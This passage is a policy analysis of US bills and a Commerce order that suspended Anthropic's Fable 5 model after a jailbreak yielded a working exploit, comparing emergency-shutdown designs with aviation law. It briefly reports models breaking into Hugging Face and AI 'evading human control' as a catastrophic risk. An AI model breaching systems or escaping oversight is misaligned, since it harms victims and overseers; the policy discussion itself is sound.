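With those changes, Commerce could require a license before Anthropic served a Chinese company or the Russian government. To reach the customer in Toronto, the drafter would also have to rewrite the definition of a foreign person of concern. To reach the student in Boston, the drafter would also have to delete the words "outside the United States." There is good reason to leave out those last two changes, because much of the harm from the June order fell on ordinary users in friendly countries. But a Russian officer can pretend to be Canadian, so a narrow bill would mostly stop people who gave their real names unless it included some duty to investigate suspicious accounts.

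The House bill needs the opposite treatment. Congress could limit it to advanced chips and named classes of model, which would exclude spreadsheets. It could also restore the 2024 phrase about using an item's functions, to make clear that API access counts, and specify whose negligence matters. It could require Commerce to report letters as well as regulations. These changes would be short, but the House and Senate would first have to agree on whether to license the use of models at all. The members who spoke in January did not debate that question.

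### The Cloud Security Act

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order, House members Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Moolenaar announced a much milder bill. They want cloud companies to be able to tell Commerce when they suspect that a customer linked to an adversary is misusing their service. Companies generally may not give the government customers' records or content, so a provider that reports its suspicions takes a legal risk, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, would create exceptions for such reports.

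Suppose an American provider notices that a new customer in Singapore is renting thousands of processors and seems to take instructions from Beijing. Under a license requirement, the provider has to stop and apply to BIS for a license before serving the customer, and it can owe a penalty if it misjudges the customer. Under the Cloud Security Act, the provider may report what it knows to Commerce, or it may say nothing and continue the service. Commerce would learn about some cases it now misses, but the Act would give it no power to end the service.

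Moolenaar makes the bill sound tougher. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary reporting. His description better fits a U.S. House draft bill of January 2026, which would have made infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers.

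The act would help little with a model like Fable 5, because its sponsors describe companies that rent out chips, such as Amazon and Google, and because a jailbreak is a flaw in the model rather than something specific to one customer. Reporting could be more useful against distillation, but only if the exceptions covered laboratories as well as cloud companies. The warning sign of distillation is an account that sends an enormous number of prompts.

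### Where the bills stand

The Senate received H.R. 2683 on January 13, 2026 and sent it to the Banking Committee, which also has S. 3519. In late July, Freshfields still gave the legislation "a meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense authorization act. Congress passes that act nearly every year, so members try to add bills to it that might not get a vote on their own.

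Lawler has tried this route twice, offering the text in September 2025 as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill and again in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 17, five days after Lutnick's letter. The June amendment uses the same broad definition of remote access that the House passed in January. The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on December 8.

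That text contains three other export control bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) explains that they deal with sales of advanced chips to China, chip smuggling and exports of chipmaking equipment. Neither account mentions the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests negotiators left it out but does not prove it. The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on forests and one called "Other Matters", and could contain a short remote access provision that the press did not report. If it does, the provision's effect on hosted models will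 depend on whose definition the negotiators chose.

The Banking Committee does not seem to have been blocking export controls in general, since Techkoll reports that its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the three chip bills. Commerce's November rule may have made a remote access bill look less urgent. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar, who had supported the bill, called the rule an important step toward keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands. The rule does not cover models, but neither he nor the bill's other sponsors had set out to regulate them.

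The defense bill was not yet law on December 9, when the House Rules Committee was due to take it up before final votes in both chambers. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Members can reintroduce the same text, but the House's 369 votes will not carry over, and the new bill will have to start in committee. The 2024 version died this way, and Lawler had to begin again in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill within two days, by 51 votes to none, but it took nine more months to reach the House floor.

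## A separate law for dangerous frontier models

Both remote access bills would let Commerce restrict only foreigners' use of a model. An American who wanted to attack a hospital could keep his account under either bill, as he could under the text of Lutnick's letter. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the letter also did not stop an American from querying Fable 5 and forwarding the answers to a foreigner (though forwarding a working exploit might need a license).

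Some commentators think export law is the wrong tool whichever way a court rules. If Commerce wins, it can cut off a nurse in Toronto while an attacker in Ohio keeps access to the model. If Commerce loses, it can no longer use its quickest way of cutting off any user. They want Congress to regulate dangerous models directly, for all users.

Restricting only foreigners is easier to defend than this suggests. The FBI can arrest a hacker in Ohio and seize his computer, but it can do little about one in Moscow. That is a good reason to worry more about foreign users when the danger is ordinary crime, but a weaker one if a single attack could kill many people, because an arrest would come too late.

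### Proposals for a new law

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a defined process. (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) He left it to Congress to decide whether such models should need a license.

Amodei had already gone further in a June 10 essay, two days before the letter. He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his comparison with aircraft, which must pass inspections before they fly. His company had supported state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but he no longer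 thought those laws were enough.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10^25 computational operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would test its models, publish a summary, and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the work. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

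Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds partly answer that charge because they exempt small rivals, but a company that had just grown past them would find the costs harder to bear than Anthropic would. Still, Anthropic did not drop the idea when the government blocked Anthropic's own model. On the night of the order, it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," in a statement quoted by the Cato Institute.

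The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Commerce publish criteria stating which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice developers get, and how they can appeal. CAISI, the testing body inside Commerce, would evaluate the model, and BIS could restrict it only if CAISI issued a written finding showing "broad, ongoing harm." The finding would have to reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

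The requirement of ongoing harm is too strict. Commerce never pointed to an attack carried out with Fable 5, so it could not have met this test in June even if real harm had been a day away. But the 30-day limit is loose enough that the June order would have ended before reaching it.

### Objections to preclearance and to singling out one company

R Street objects to preclearance, a requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. President Trump had considered a 90-day government review of new models but cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that it would slow them down relative to China. In R Street's view, Lutnick's letter imposed the preclearance that the President's June 2 order had just ruled out, with less process than the voluntary review.

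R Street also thinks Commerce singled out a company the administration already disliked, since the same technique worked on other public models. It fears that any later administration could use the precedent against an inconvenient laboratory.

Cato judges the order by rule-of-law principles: people should be able to learn the rules in advance, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike. Cato argues that if Commerce had this power and needed to use it, it should have been sending letters to other laboratories too.

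Neither organization rejects legislation altogether. Cato asks Congress to pass a framework for governing AI, and R Street wants durable, predictable rules. But the misuse R Street fears could happen under a statute too, because Congress would be giving every future administration clear authority for a power whose legal basis is now doubtful. Cato's principle of equal treatment could also lead to more restrictions. An administration that applied it literally in June could have shut down GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 along with Fable 5.

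A power to issue emergency orders is easier to reconcile with these objections than a licensing system is. Under such a power, a developer can release its model without permission, and the government has to justify stopping the release.

### The bills in this Congress

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The two had circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section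 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act the same week, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers would have to keep the technical means to do so. In a news story reproduced in his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, Lieu also cited the White House's clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic and said the government needs "clear authority and process".

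Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have had a bill pending since 2025. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would run a testing program, and nobody could deploy a covered model without complying with it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation, so it would help less in an emergency than the two House bills.

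| Bill | Who decides | Models covered | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Over 10^26 training operations | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, after consulting Commerce | Over $100 million in training computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from such models | Order an emergency shutdown |
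| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Secretary of Energy | Over 10^26 training operations | Require compliance with a testing program before deployment |

Moran's separate bill on incident reports, described in *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), would require developers to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities and security breaches within seven days. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst ones. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far more drastic bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a new Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

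Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a broader law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In June, Axios had described Amodei's ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, but by September senators were considering the most controversial of them.

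State law is a hard issue for all these negotiators. In a September 16 letter (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition including Consumer Reports asked the Senate to set binding federal standards, require independent audits and let states go further. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

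### Which models a law should cover

The threshold of 10^26 training operations in two of these bills may be too high. If Fable 5 took fewer operations to train, neither bill would cover the model that started this dispute.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could not correct this, because section 3(f) lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The drafters evidently expected dangerous models to need increasing amounts of computing, and wanted to release smaller developers from the rules over time. But better training methods have tended to reduce the computing such models need. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 is more likely to include the company's own models, but it too would become outdated if Congress fixed it in a statute.

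The Kill Switch Act measures computing by its price, which has the same weakness, but DHS would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Another difficulty is that a model on its third day of sale might not yet meet the Act's revenue test, depending on how DHS counted revenue.

A threshold based on what a model can do can also go out of date, because ordinary models may soon pass a test that only the best model passes now. Anthropic points out that AI models could barely write code a few years ago, and that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

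Congress could also easily set such a threshold too low. If it had defined a dangerous model as one that could reproduce the exploit Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, the definition would have covered every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. A threshold set at Mythos Preview's record would probably have excluded the weakest of those models, but competitors could reach it before Congress amended the law.

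Congress could instead define the harm and let an agency choose the tests. A billion dollars of damage will mean much the same in a few years, even if developers' methods change. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk this way, but a model must first pass a computing threshold, which new methods can make outdated. The simplest fix would be to let Commerce lower the threshold as well as raise it.

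### What officials would have to find

To issue an emergency order under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon or by evading human control.

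*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on this high bar. Amazon's researchers had found some minor, known flaws and one working exploit, which is far less than a billion dollars of damage. Lutnick could have argued that a safeguard that failed once might fail again on something much worse, but he would have had to do so in writing and give the facts.

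Anthropic's best defense in June was that other models could do the same thing. The bill would limit that defense. It excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic could therefore defend Fable 5 by pointing to a published textbook, but not to GPT-5.5. This limit makes some sense, since otherwise every developer could excuse its model by pointing to the others. Anthropic could still argue that Fable 5 does not "materially contribute" to an attack that a small, cheap model would support equally well.

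Who tests a model matters as much as the standard it must meet. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* complains that the country has no neutral way to settle whether a model is too dangerous to sell. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private testers. The largest developers would hire a Commerce-licensed firm, and the firm would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

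The institute was assessing a framework that requires CAISI to test each model before release but does not let it block the release. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead. The rule's strength therefore depends on whether CAISI has enough staff to test models on time. The Atlantic Council calls CAISI underfunded and notes that it has no confirmed director.

For an emergency, CAISI still looks like the better choice, because it could start work the same night and has no client to please. The FRONTIER Act would not require its involvement. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. He would have to prepare a technical assessment only if he had already published methods for one, so he could avoid the assessment by publishing none. Kessler and Anthropic both cited CAISI's work in their own favor, and a published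 finding in June would have shown what CAISI concluded about the risk.

### All users or only some

A law on dangerous models could cover everyone, including Americans, which would make an order under it both stronger and easier to obey. Anthropic could not check nationality in June, but it could comply with an order that applied to everyone by changing what the model does.

The FRONTIER Act allows that kind of precision. The Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, or make release depend on a named safeguard. He could still cut off only foreigners. He would not have to start with the mildest measure, but he would have to lift any part of the order that was not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could apply for that on the first day, asking to keep providing harmless services such as translation, and the Secretary would have 14 days to reply.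 An order limited to attack code would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

The bill does not require equal treatment of similar models. A company could argue in court that the Secretary had restricted it but not a competitor, since an unexplained difference can make a decision arbitrary. A drafter could go further by requiring officials to run the same tests on comparable models and explain why they restricted one and not another.

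### How aviation and product safety law handle emergencies

Amodei's comparison with aircraft is about inspection before flight. Aviation law also has an emergency power, which is closer to what Commerce wanted in June. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides there is an emergency, it can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues. The board must decide the full appeal within 60 days, and a federal court can review its decision.

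The FAA can also ground a whole type of aircraft. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes, and kept it grounded for twenty months while Boeing fixed it. Under a firm 30-day limit, airlines could have flown the plane again before it was fixed. So a law on AI models needs to let officials renew an order, but only after they review the evidence again.

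With consumer products, the court usually comes first. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission thinks a product is imminently hazardous, it can sue in federal court, where a judge can order a recall. The commission can also order a recall itself, but only after offering a hearing.

The aviation approach suits a hosted model better, because a jailbreak can spread online in an hour. A hosted model is also unusually easy to recall. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of the letter and could have restored it just as fast, whereas the maker of a faulty heater has to find everyone who bought one. A mistaken order therefore does less harm, as long as somebody independent checks it within days.

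### A seven-day order in June 2026

A drafter could combine the aviation rules with the Atlantic Council's proposals in this way:

1. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model for seven days. He must state in writing what harm he fears and what change would end the order, and send both to Congress within 48 hours.
2. The developer has 48 hours to ask a federal judge whether there is an emergency. The judge has five days to answer.
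3. The order lapses after seven days unless CAISI publishes a finding that supports it, leaving out details that would help attackers. The finding has to compare the model with others on the market.
4. With that finding, the order can run for another 30 days, subject to ordinary court review. Commerce can renew it only after new tests.
5. Once an order has lapsed, Commerce cannot issue another on the same facts.

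When Amazon called on Thursday, June 11, officials would have needed the researchers' report itself, not just an account of it, because Lutnick would soon have to describe the harm in writing.

On Friday afternoon, officials would have shown Anthropic the report instead of giving it 90 minutes and no details. If the company still refused to act, Lutnick could have ordered it at 5:21 p.m. to make Fable 5 refuse all computer security questions, from Americans as well as foreigners. Users could have kept using the model for everything else. If he doubted that the classifiers would catch those questions, he could have suspended the model completely.

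Congress would have had the order and the reasons for it by 5:21 p.m. on Sunday, June 14, and Anthropic would have had until that evening to go to a judge. In fact, House members wrote to Lutnick four days later to ask what evidence he had.

On Monday, Anthropic's technical staff arrived at Commerce, as they did in reality. CAISI would have spent the week running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and its competitors. The judge would have had until Friday, June 19 to rule, and the order would have lapsed that evening without a finding from CAISI. (June 19 is a federal holiday, so the statute would have to say whether the deadlines still ran.)

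If CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's later report that even a small model could reproduce the exploit, it would have had little to publish. Fable 5 would have come back in full on June 19, eleven days before Lutnick withdrew the controls. If CAISI had found something worse, the restriction could have continued until July 19. Legion, the customer that sued on June 23, would then have had a public finding to challenge, and Commerce would have had to say whether competing models had the same problem.

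Anthropic would also have had less reason to bargain. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity. Those may be good commitments, but a company can decide more freely whether to make them if it knows the order will soon expire.

Seven days might be too short, since Anthropic's review with the government and Amazon took two weeks. CAISI could have to choose between a hasty finding and letting a dangerous model return. Secrecy is another problem. If officials had really acted because they feared China had gained access to Mythos, CAISI could not have published much without exposing intelligence sources. The judge could read the classified evidence in private, but the public would have to trust the result.

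The FRONTIER Act would delay court review much longer. If Lutnick had served an order under it on June 12 and Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 15, Commerce would have had until July 15 to decide. Anthropic would have seen the government's evidence, and Commerce would have had to prove its case, but to a hearing officer whom the Secretary could choose. The first order could have lasted until July 22. Until the Secretary issued a final order, no court could have reviewed it, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. So an eighteen-day order could again have ended without a court ruling. The public would also have had to wait, because the bill requires publication of final orders and of decisions to lift an order, but not of the first order.

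After a final order, Anthropic could ask a federal district court in Washington to decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily. That is far more judicial review than it can get under ECRA. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.

The bill would also limit the use of export law against models. Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an order issued any other way. But Commerce could avoid this limit by citing a smaller danger. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that an item would reach foreign military intelligence, and that risk need not threaten 50 lives or a billion dollars of property. If a court had accepted the access theory, Commerce could still send an export letter on that ground, with no hearing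 and no end date. To prevent that, the bill would have to apply its deadlines and court review to any export order that restricts the use of a hosted model.
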